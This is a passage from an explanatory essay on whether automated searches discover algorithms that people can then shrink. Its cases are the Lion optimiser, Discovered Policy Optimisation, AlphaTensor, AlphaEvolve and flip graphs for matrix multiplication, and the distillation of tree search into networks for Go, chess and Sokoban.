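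A rule that trains small networks well may fail on large ones. Chen and colleagues intended to use their rules on tasks more than 10,000 times larger than the search tasks. As a search progressed, results on a task about 500 times larger often began to fall while the score on the small task was still rising. This happened early in about half of 50 searches. To select rules that transferred, they retested promising programs on a task ten times larger than the original. If a program still beat the baseline, they tested it on a task 100 times larger.

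The program that survived was longer than it needed to be. The table follows it through the two stages of simplification.

| Version | Statements | How Chen and colleagues obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw program | 21 | Search and selection |
| Shortened program | 12 | Software removed statements that did not affect the result |
| Lion | 6 | People removed steps of no measurable value and rewrote the rest |

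The raw program squared a number, took the square root of the result, and divided the original number by that root. This gives 1 or −1, so one sign function could replace all three steps. The program also limited the size of the gradients and applied an inverse sine to them, but removing both operations caused no loss in quality. It updated its running average of past gradients in two steps, which people merged into one. Chen and colleagues describe the merged step as keeping about 0.99 of the old average, but the constants in the raw program multiply to about 0.998. These figures correspond to memories of roughly 100 and 500 training steps, so the final rule differs slightly from the one the search found.

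For a parameter θ with gradient g and running average m, Lion does the following at each training step.

1. It mixes the average with the new gradient: c = 0.9m + 0.1g.
2. It changes the parameter: θ becomes θ − η(sign(c) + λθ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay.
3. It updates the average: m becomes 0.99m + 0.01g.

For example, suppose θ is 0.5, m is 0.02, g is −0.3, η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1. Then c = 0.018 − 0.03 = −0.012, and its sign is −1. The parameter changes by −0.0001 × (−1 + 0.05), so it rises to 0.500095, and the average falls to 0.0168. The positive average alone would have moved the parameter down, but the new gradient was large enough to reverse the direction. A gradient of −3 would have moved the parameter by the same amount, because only the sign of c enters the update.

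Adam also keeps a running average of the squared gradient, which it uses to scale each step. It therefore stores two numbers for every parameter, while Lion stores one. At four bytes per number, a network with a billion parameters needs 8 gigabytes for Adam's averages and 4 for Lion's. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, training an image network took at least 16 chips with AdamW but only 8 with Lion. Lion also usually completed its steps 2 to 15 per cent faster than AdamW or Adafactor, another hand-designed optimiser. These savings apply only to training, because a finished network of a given size needs the same memory and computation to run whichever optimiser trained it.

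### How new and how general Lion is

People had used the sign of the gradient in optimisers since the 1990s. Lion is unusual because it uses one mixture of old and new gradients to set the direction and a different one to update its memory. When Chen and colleagues made the two mixtures the same, accuracy on an image task fell from 79.5 to about 78.2 per cent, below AdamW's 78.9. The search thus found a useful combination that people had apparently overlooked.

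The measure that Byrnes applied to Co-Reyes and colleagues gives an estimate of how much information this took. Chen and colleagues allowed about 45 functions. If each statement can also draw on ten variables, the three lines that distinguish Lion from AdamW take about 33 bits to specify, plus two constants. This supports Byrnes's view that searches fill small gaps in human designs. It also shows that a few dozen bits can take a lot of computation to find and still be useful, since Google has used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on its search advertisements.

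Lion works well on tasks that were not used in the search, but its advantage varies. It raised the accuracy of one image transformer from 75.5 to 77.4 per cent, and an image generator trained with Lion reached the final quality achieved with AdamW in 2.3 times fewer steps. On an older type of image network the gain was only 0.1 percentage points. Three language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters predicted text equally well whether trained with Lion or Adafactor, but did slightly better on other language tests when trained with Lion. Chen and colleagues expect no advantage when each step uses fewer than 64 examples.

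Later assessments are similarly mixed. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) rates Lion's results as better than or comparable to those of the Adam family on several large tasks. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that the sudden jump between −1 and 1 in Lion's updates can stop some models from converging, and presents a refined version that replaces the jump with a smooth curve. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also found an optimiser with sign-based updates, though it kept some of Adam's scaling. That search used training runs of only 500 steps, so its result may not hold for longer ones.

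People have meanwhile continued to design optimisers by hand. Muon, which appeared in 2024 and has since been used to train several large language models, treats the update to each layer as a matrix and evens out its strength in different directions. This requires matrix multiplication, which was not among the functions available to Lion's search, so the search could not have found Muon however long it ran. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space favoured algorithms similar to popular ones and could not express more advanced methods.

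### A network rewritten as a formula

Lion was a program from the start, so people could simplify it line by line. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) instead searched for a rule in the form of a neural network, then wrote a formula based on what the network had learned.

In reinforcement learning, training becomes unstable if the policy (the network that chooses actions) changes too much at once. The popular hand-designed method PPO prevents this with a penalty that depends on the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one, and on the advantage A, which measures how much better the action was than average.

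Suppose a policy's probability of choosing an action rises from 20 to 30 per cent, so the ratio r is 1.5. If A is 2, the action contributes r × A = 3 to the score that training is meant to raise. With a limit of 1.2 on r, PPO subtracts (1.5 − 1.2) × 2 = 0.6, leaving 2.4. A ratio of 1.2 would also give 2.4, so raising the action's probability above 24 per cent doesn't increase the score.

Lu and colleagues replaced this penalty with a small network that takes several transformed versions of r and A as inputs. To train it, they made random variations of the network, used each to train agents from scratch in simulated physical tasks, and moved the network towards the variations whose agents earned more reward. They called the result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO).

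People supplied much of the structure. An existing theory guarantees that a family of such methods will keep improving the policy, at least in idealised settings, if the penalty is never negative and is flat and zero where the policy has not changed. Lu and colleagues built the network so that it always met these requirements. They also started the main version close to PPO, because this gave better results and transferred better to new tasks. A version that started from scratch learned to remove the incentive for change beyond a certain ratio, much as PPO does. Its network had about 68,000 parameters, judging by its dimensions, while the PPO rule it partly rediscovered can be written in one line.

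The researchers then plotted how the main version's penalty varied with r and A and looked for patterns. One feature, which they called rollback, made the agent more optimistic about actions that had scored poorly in the past. They wrote a formula containing the features they considered important, which they named Discovered Policy Optimisation. They report that the network and the formula both outperformed PPO, the best-known hand-designed alternative, including on tasks they had not used to train the network. The formula therefore kept the network's advantage over PPO with a far shorter description.

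This is strong evidence that a rule found by search can be reduced to a compact form, but weaker evidence that the search was necessary. The rule has only two underlying inputs, so its whole behaviour fits on one chart. An expert might have reached the formula by modifying PPO, but nobody had, and Lu and colleagues credit the trained network with the ideas behind it.

### Where the reduction stops working

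Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, tested whether other learned rules could be reduced in the same way. They started with rules that were neural networks and distilled each into a network of the same size, a network with layers half as wide, and, where practical, a formula. Distillation used artificial inputs, so it needed no further reinforcement learning data. To produce the formulas, an evolutionary program searched for expressions whose outputs nearly matched the network's. The team also asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose rules as code.

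The learned rules were LPO, LPG and three optimisers. The simplest optimiser uses only parameters, gradients and averages of past gradients. The other two are versions of OPEN, which also uses information such as how far training has progressed and how active each neuron is. One version of OPEN has a memory, as does LPG, which replaces most of the usual method for updating a policy.

| Learned rule | Distilled into a network | Distilled into a formula | Proposed by a language model |
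|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | About as good, sometimes slightly better on new tasks | About as good | Worse on the training tasks, best on new ones |
| Simple optimiser | Smaller networks sometimes worse | Poor | Best overall |
| OPEN without memory | Same-size networks sometimes slightly better, smaller ones sometimes worse | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | Poor | Untested | Good on new tasks |
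| LPG | Higher average on new tasks, with wide uncertainty | Untested | Untested |

Formulas worked for LPO but not for more complicated rules. OPEN has 20 inputs, and the search for a formula tended to settle on simple expressions that were almost constant. Rules with memory are harder still, because a formula that looked back over 20 steps of OPEN or LPG would need at least 380 variables, which Goldie and colleagues considered impractical. A better search might still find short formulas for these rules, but the failures show that the success of Discovered Policy Optimisation depended partly on how few inputs its rule had.

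Goldie and colleagues also found that turning a network into a formula rarely improved its performance, which counts against Chen and colleagues' suggestion that rules written as short programs should generalise better than networks. Copying a rule into another network of the same size was more promising, perhaps because the copy smoothed out quirks the original had picked up from its training tasks. But the copy is no smaller and takes no less compute to run. Goldie and colleagues trained each original rule only once because training was expensive, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

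Some of the most capable learned rules are neural networks. DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, is a successor to LPG. A population of agents learned in many different environments, and the search adjusted their shared learning rule according to how well they did. The resulting rule outperformed hand-designed ones on Atari games, and it outperformed several strong methods on benchmarks that the search had not used. This shows that search can produce a competitive learning algorithm, but it supports only the discovery half of the hypothesis, because the rule is a neural network and not a compact formula.

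VeLO, a learned optimiser that Luke Metz and colleagues at Google released in 2022, shows how much compute this approach can require. Goldie and colleagues cite that team's work in saying that such experiments can take thousands of TPU-months. Lion's search took about 100, although the chips may not be directly comparable. Chen and colleagues say that optimisers that are themselves networks are typically trained on a limited number of small tasks and struggle with much larger models and longer training runs. Lion also had to work on tasks much larger than those used in its search, but its rule has so few parts that people could check which ones were needed.

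### Language models that propose training code

An evolutionary search changes code blindly, so nearly all of its candidates are useless. A language model can make informed changes, and Goldie and colleagues note that searches that use one usually test tens of candidates instead of thousands. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also uses language models to search for algorithms in mathematics and computing. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford thesis, Yang (2026) applies the approach to AI research, using language models to propose ideas and an automated system to carry them out. Yang argues that this lets AI explore more configurations of learning algorithms than human researchers could by hand.

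A search can explore more configurations without finding a new kind of algorithm. In the experiments by Goldie and colleagues, each language-model search began with a good human-written rule, and the best results stayed close to it. The replacements for LPO closely resembled PPO, which probably explains why they transferred so well to new tasks. For the version of OPEN with memory, the search began from Adam and found its best rule early. That rule was very similar to Adam but used a separate learning rate for each layer. Later attempts to use more of the available information made the rule much worse.

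The good scores also depended on a learning rate that the researchers had tuned for the starting algorithm in each environment, including those they used as new tasks. The language model also drew on human knowledge from its training text, which covers gradient-based optimisers extensively. This makes it much harder to say what the search discovered than it was for AutoML-Zero, which started from empty programs. Goldie and colleagues could not run the language-model test on LPG because they found no comparable algorithm in the literature to start from.

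## Matrix multiplication: algorithms found by AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

Researchers can prove that a matrix multiplication algorithm gives the right answer for every input, whereas they could judge the learning rules in AutoML-Zero and Lion only by trying them on sample tasks. They also have a strong reason to look for faster algorithms, because most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication.

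A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices comes from multiplying each number in a row of the first by the number in the same position in a column of the second, then adding the results. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices this way takes eight multiplications and four additions.

### From a small saving to a general algorithm

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications. The first matrix has a and b in its top row and c and d below, and the second has e and f above g and h. The table shows Strassen's seven products when a to h are 1 to 8.

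| Product | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | (a + d)(e + h) | 65 |
| m₂ | (c + d)e | 35 |
| m₃ | a(f − h) | −2 |
| m₄ | d(g − e) | 8 |
| m₅ | (a + b)h | 24 |
| m₆ | (c − a)(e + f) | 22 |
| m₇ | (b − d)(g + h) | −30 |

The top left entry of the product is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ = 19, which matches the usual calculation, 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. The top right is m₃ + m₅ = 22, the bottom left is m₂ + m₄ = 43, and the bottom right is m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ = 50.

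Strassen's method takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it isn't worthwhile for single numbers. But the formulas never swap the order of two factors, so they still hold when each letter stands for a block of a larger matrix. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 blocks takes about 2 billion operations, while adding them takes 1 million. For blocks of this size, the method saves about 2 billion operations and adds only 14 million.

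The same trick works recursively inside each block. Every time the width of the matrix doubles, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of seven instead of eight, so multiplying two N × N matrices takes about N^2.807 multiplications instead of N³, where the exponent 2.807 is log₂ 7. In general, a scheme that multiplies n × n blocks with R multiplications gives an exponent of logₙ R. The table compares schemes for 4 × 4 blocks, applied recursively six times to reach a width of 4,096.

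| Multiplications per 4 × 4 step | Exponent | Multiplications for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (standard method) | 3 | 68.7 billion |
| 49 (Strassen's method twice) | 2.807 | 13.8 billion |
| 48 | 2.792 | 12.2 billion |
| 47 | 2.777 | 10.8 billion |

A search therefore only has to find a small table of coefficients, which recursion turns into an algorithm for matrices of any size. This is more general than anything the earlier cases produced, though people supplied the recursion.

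### AlphaTensor

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the problem into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor, that records which products of matrix entries are added to form each entry of the answer. For 4 × 4 matrices, the tensor is 16 × 16 × 16 and contains 64 ones, one for each multiplication in the standard method.

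On each move, the player picks one multiplication by choosing a combination of entries from the first matrix, a combination from the second, and the parts of the answer that will use the result. The game subtracts that multiplication's contribution from the tensor and ends when every number is zero. The contributions of the chosen multiplications then add up to the original tensor, which proves the scheme correct. The player loses one point per move, so the scheme with the fewest multiplications scores best.

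Most versions of the game have more than a trillion possible moves at each turn, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. In arithmetic modulo 2, where a coefficient can only be 0 or 1, each move in the 4 × 4 game sets 48 bits, so there are about 280 trillion possible moves. AlphaTensor, the DeepMind system that played the game, used a neural network to suggest moves and a tree search to explore where they led.

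AlphaTensor wasn't given any known schemes, but its designers generated 5 million practice puzzles for it by multiplying out random schemes, which is easy even though solving such a puzzle is hard. They also rewrote each target tensor in about 100,000 different coordinate systems, so that the system only had to succeed in one of them. Training took about a week on 64 TPU cores, with 1,600 more processes playing games.

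AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on 49. The scheme works only modulo 2 because it relies on 1 + 1 = 0 to cancel two unwanted copies of a term, which in ordinary arithmetic would add up to twice the term. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor found over 14,000 new schemes with 49 multiplications but none with fewer. It improved on the record for some other shapes, such as a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 one, where it reduced the count from 80 to 76.

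One of AlphaTensor's less famous results is closer to the discovery of a general algorithm. Fawzi and colleagues had it search for ways to multiply a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. They noticed a pattern in its solutions for small sizes, generalised it themselves, and proved that it works for every size n. The resulting algorithm needs (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as earlier methods for large n.

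### Flip graphs

The same month, Kauers and Moosbauer announced that they could match the 47 multiplications with a random walk. The walk in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022) starts from a working scheme, such as the standard method, and repeatedly changes it in ways that keep it correct.

The basic change is called a flip. Suppose a scheme computes x × y for one part of the answer, p, and x × z for another part, q. It could instead compute x × (y + z) for p and x × z for q, and then subtract x × z from p. The answer and the number of multiplications stay the same, but one of the products is different. After enough flips, a product may become redundant. For example, a scheme that contains x × y, x × z and x × (y + z) can drop the last one and use the sum of the other two.

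The program flips at random and removes a multiplication whenever it can. It uses no neural network and almost no memory, and it can take 100 million steps within minutes. For 3 × 3 matrices, over 95 per cent of walks went from 27 multiplications to 23, the record since 1976, within 10 million steps. For larger matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer kept a pool of 20,000 schemes for each number of multiplications and started new walks from them.

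| Matrices | Arithmetic | Previous best | Flip-graph search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | Modulo 2 | 47 (AlphaTensor) | 47 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 63 (AlphaTensor) | 60 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | Ordinary | 63 (AlphaTensor) | 62 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 96 (AlphaTensor) | 95 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Ordinary | 98 (Sedoglavic and Smirnov) | 97 |

This is good evidence that finding the 47-multiplication scheme did not require a large neural network. AlphaTensor came first and may have helped by showing that 47 was possible, but the walk from the standard method used nothing AlphaTensor had found. For 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2, however, walks from the standard method got stuck at 97 multiplications. Kauers and Moosbauer reached 95 only by starting from AlphaTensor's scheme, and those walks took seconds. In this case, AlphaTensor's larger search had found a region that the walks from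 the standard method missed.

Kauers and Moosbauer also tried to extend their schemes beyond arithmetic modulo 2, but none of their more than 100,000 schemes with 47 multiplications worked even modulo 4.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches over programs. Its search loop starts with a working program and a way to score it (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

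1. The system selects some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model (a mixture of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro) proposes changes to the code.
3. An evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The system stores promising programs in the database, where they become starting points for further changes.

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve's database held programs that search for multiplication schemes, rather than the schemes themselves. AlphaEvolve scored each program by how few multiplications it achieved. The first program used an ordinary gradient method to adjust the coefficients until they fit the tensor. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise, a penalty that pushes coefficients towards whole and half numbers, and several other techniques. The resulting programs set records for 14 matrix shapes.

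The best-known of these algorithms multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications and has complex-number coefficients. Novikov and colleagues present it as the first improvement on 49 multiplications in 56 years, outside arithmetic modulo 2. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work on blocks, so they can't be applied recursively. Priority is less clear than that claim suggests, since Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, mention an earlier announcement of a similar result.

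It is harder to say whether finding the 48-multiplication scheme required a search on this scale. Plain gradient training doesn't seem to be enough. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) reports that none of 400 attempts from random starting values, each lasting up to 10 million steps, found such a scheme. Novikov and colleagues also got worse results when they had the language model repeatedly edit the original program instead of building on earlier improvements. But both alternatives are weak, and a well-designed method without a language model might have found a 48-multiplication scheme too.

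Simple methods have remained competitive. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) extended the random walks to move between matrices of different shapes. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) then lowered the best known number of multiplications for 207 shapes. Only about a tenth of these improvements came from the walks alone, and most came from a construction that combines schemes for smaller matrices. For 4 × 4 matrices outside arithmetic modulo 2, the record is still 48 multiplications. The best proven lower bound is 34, so nobody knows how much further the number can fall.

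Theorists have known of far lower exponents for decades, and by 2022 the best was about 2.372, but the algorithms that achieve them are impractical. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve modified a program that calculates bounds on the exponent and found a slightly better bound.

### What became cheaper afterwards

AlphaEvolve's complex coefficients were a serious drawback for matrices of real numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, which outweighs the saving at any practical size. Dumas and colleagues removed the complex coefficients without a new search for schemes. A matrix product doesn't change if you multiply the first matrix by some matrix V and the second by the inverse of V, because the two cancel. Changes of this kind turn one scheme into another with the same number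 of multiplications, and they found one that removed all the imaginary parts. The new scheme has only fractions as coefficients and works in every number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0.

They then reduced the other operations. Their formula for the total implies that their program needs 315 additions and scalings for each 4 × 4 step. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces this to 204. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) makes similar reductions for 93 other shapes, with schemes that use only −1, 0 and 1 as coefficients, so a program never has to scale anything.

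The 3 × 3 case has a longer history of such reductions. The number of multiplications has stayed at 23 since 1976, but *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) cites a series of papers that reduced the number of additions from 60 to 58, 56, 55, 52 and then 51. In *A 52-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3 x 3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026), a program compared many schemes modulo 2, and the author then extended one of the best to ordinary arithmetic.

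These changes reduce the amount of computation, and some of them started from an algorithm that an automated search had found. But the reductions are small compared with what the hypothesis describes, because they leave the exponent unchanged. The large reduction, from 64 multiplications to 49, 48 or 47, was the searches' original goal. AlphaTensor lost a point for every multiplication, so its scoring did not reward finding an inefficient general algorithm that someone could shrink later. Such an algorithm was also unnecessary, since the standard method is general and has long been known.

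The flip graph method comes closer to supporting the reduction claim. It starts with a general but inefficient algorithm and reduces the number of multiplications step by step, keeping the algorithm correct throughout. But people wrote the starting algorithm, so the method shows only that optimisation can reduce a known algorithm.

The faster algorithm also has a longer description. The standard method takes a few lines of code for any size of matrix. A scheme with 47 multiplications needs a table of 47 × 48 = 2,256 zeros and ones, which takes up to 2,256 bits, plus the code for the recursion. This is the opposite of what happened in modular addition, where the network moved from a long description to a shorter one.

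### Why fewer multiplications may not save time

Replacing 49 multiplications with 48 saves at most 2 per cent per level of recursion, and real programs use few levels because chips have very fast built-in routines for multiplying moderately sized blocks. The extra additions can easily use up that saving. A chip can use each number 2,048 times when multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 blocks but only once when adding them, so during addition it may spend most of the time waiting for memory. Fast schemes can also increase rounding errors, which is why *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) looks for a more accurate scheme with 48 multiplications.

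Fawzi and colleagues rewarded AlphaTensor for speed on a particular chip. The schemes it found used the same number of multiplications as Strassen's method applied twice and more additions, but they ran faster because the compiler could merge their operations. According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, they were 10 to 20 per cent faster than commonly used algorithms. Schemes tuned for one chip did less well on another.

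The 48-multiplication scheme likewise played no part in the practical gains that Google reported for AlphaEvolve in 2025.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain reported by Novikov and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of computing capacity |
| The rule that divides matrix multiplications into pieces when Google trains Gemini | 23% faster on average, and 1% off total training time |
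| Compiler-generated code for attention in a transformer | 32% faster |

The rule for dividing up matrices changes only how the work fits the chip, not the multiplication method. Novikov and colleagues developed it on half of a collection of real matrix shapes and tested it on the other half, so it generalises at least to similar work. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported more gains of this kind, based on the company's own figures, including a 20 per cent cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage.

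In all of these engineering cases, AlphaEvolve started with working code and made it more efficient. These cases are better evidence for the reduction claim than the 48-multiplication algorithm is, although engineers or their compilers had produced the original code.

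## Chess and Go: tree search trained into a network

AlphaTensor's combination of a neural network and a tree search came from DeepMind's programs for board games. These programs test the reduction claim quite directly. A tree search examines many positions to choose one move, and the programs use the result to train the network to choose a similar move from the current position alone. The network stays the same size, so any saving is in the computation needed to choose a move.

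### How the search trains the network

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Training repeats four steps.

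1. In each position, the program runs a tree search made up of many simulations. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. A move counts as promising if its average evaluation is high, or if the network gave it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it.
2. The program counts how often the search tried each move, converts the counts into probabilities π, and uses these to pick its move.
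3. When the game ends, the program stores every position with its π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum covers every possible move a, θ stands for the network's parameters, and c sets the strength of weight decay.

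For example, suppose a search tries three moves 60, 30 and 10 times. In the simplest version, these counts become the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the network had given the moves 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the middle term of the loss is 1.29. It falls to its minimum of 0.90 when the network's probabilities match the search's. If the network forecast a result of 0.2 and the player won, the first term adds 0.8², or 0.64. The search ranked first the move that the network had ranked last, and training pushes the network to give that move a higher probability from the start. The next search can then use its simulations to explore the positions that follow it.

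AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move. Nearly all the computation in this kind of training goes into playing the games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which applied the method to Connect Four and Pentago, leaves out the computation used to update the network because it is much smaller.

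Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and tested it with and without search.

| Player | Search during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
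| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

The network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors. The network had therefore learned much of what the searches found during training. But search still added 2,130 Elo points. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75 per cent of games, so if the scale holds for a gap this large, the full program would beat the network alone more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

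The training method itself leaves some gap between the network and the search. Once the network can predict the results of one search, it makes the next search stronger, so the network must then be trained to predict those better results.

People wrote the tree search and supplied the rules, but AlphaGo Zero learned to judge positions on its own. It rediscovered standard corner sequences and came to prefer some that professionals hadn't known. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human expert games. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but the program using it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day of training. A later DeepMind paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. The training method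 is therefore fairly general, although each trained network plays only one game.

### The exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far extra training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. On a 9 × 9 board, a player trained with ten times as much computation needed about 15 times less computation during play to reach the same strength. This trade-off holds until the search covers only a single position, when the network is playing without any search ahead.

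Suppose that training takes as much compute as a billion network evaluations and that the player then needs 225 evaluations per move. If the network stays the same size, the following choices give the same playing strength at Jones's rate.

| Training cost, in evaluations | Evaluations per move | Moves needed to repay the latest increase in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 225 | – |
| 10 billion | 15 | 43 million |
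| 100 billion | 1 | 6.4 billion |

The first increase in training requires 9 billion evaluations and saves 210 per move, while the second requires 90 billion and saves only 14. Moving computation from play into training therefore reduces the total only for a player that makes a very large number of moves, and the last part of the search takes by far the most training to remove.

Jones had expected a given improvement to need much less computation during play than in training, and was surprised that one kind of computation could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search during play only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions that might arise.

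Jones also looked for sudden improvements, which might show that a network had learned a key insight, but found that strength rose smoothly with training, unlike the jump in grokking. This may be because playing Hex well depends on many separate pieces of knowledge, though he cautions that the smoothness could be peculiar to Hex. The exchange rate may not hold for Go, because it comes from a board small enough for his best players to play perfectly.

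### Learning chess from Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the results of a separate program's search. Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates would take a single processor about 24 years. A trained network plays by scoring each legal move and choosing the one with the highest score.

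The table compares these transformers with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. "Network alone" means the network that suggests moves.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
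| AlphaZero, network alone | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, network alone | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The largest transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It can't have done this by memorising, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data, which also contained only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions. Against other programs on Lichess, however, it was rated 2,299, compared with 2,713 for the version of Stockfish used to train it.

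Part of the difference comes from trouble finishing games. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced win as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so the network can't distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five. It also has no record of its earlier moves, so it may switch between winning plans without completing any. People often resign in such positions, but programs play on. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that lets Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all of them look certain to win, so the Lichess ratings include a little help from search. A chess master who reviewed the games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than people do.

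The transformers replace explicit search with a large fixed computation, and it isn't clear that they need less computation per turn. The largest one processes 79 symbols for each of about 30 legal moves. At two operations per parameter for each symbol, that is about 1.3 trillion operations per turn, probably more than Stockfish performs in its 1.5 seconds of work on one processor. Ruoss and colleagues say that their models are impractically slow and would do badly in computer tournaments with limits on computation. They also acknowledge that the chess-specific transformers in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper from the Leela project, play better at a similar size with less computation, so a better design could reduce the computation needed.

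The experiment also doesn't test discovery, because people wrote Stockfish's tree search, and its evaluation network learned from an earlier version built on human chess knowledge. Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to reproduce the results of a search that already works. It can reproduce most of them, though the researchers don't know whether larger networks would close the remaining gap.

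### Shortening the search itself

A network can also learn to carry out a search step by step and then to do it in fewer steps. In *Beyond A∗*, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to do this on mazes and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Lehnert and colleagues started from A*, a standard search method that people designed in the 1960s. A* keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet explored, and next explores the one with the lowest total of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. A position reached in four steps with an estimated three to go has a total of 7, so A* explores it before one reached in two steps with an estimated six to go, which has a total of 8. The researchers wrote out every step of such searches as text, followed by the solution, and trained transformers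 to produce the whole record.

This version of A* broke ties at random, so the trained model could produce several different searches for one puzzle. Lehnert and colleagues generated many searches, kept those that were shorter than the original and still ended in the best solution, and trained the model further on them. The resulting model, Searchformer, found the best solution to 93.7 per cent of Sokoban puzzles it hadn't seen. It used 26.8 per cent fewer search steps than A*, a figure the paper gives as an average in one place and a maximum in another.

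The model did shorten a general algorithm, and nobody designed the shorter searches. But it lost some reliability along with the extra steps, since A* would have found the best solution to every puzzle. Each of the model's steps also takes much more computation. The smallest maze model had 15 million parameters, so it needs about 30 million operations to write each symbol, and recording a single step takes five symbols. An ordinary A* program needs a tiny fraction of that. Total computation fell only relative to the first version of the model.

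Lehnert and colleagues also trained models on the solutions alone. In the maze experiments, when training examples were scarce, these models did much worse than models that were also trained on the intermediate steps, even when the solution-only models were several times larger. The intermediate steps contained information that the final answers lacked, as in the parity experiments, where a partly trained teacher model helped more than a perfect one. Developers now use related methods to train language models to reason in text.

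### Stored judgements or an inner search

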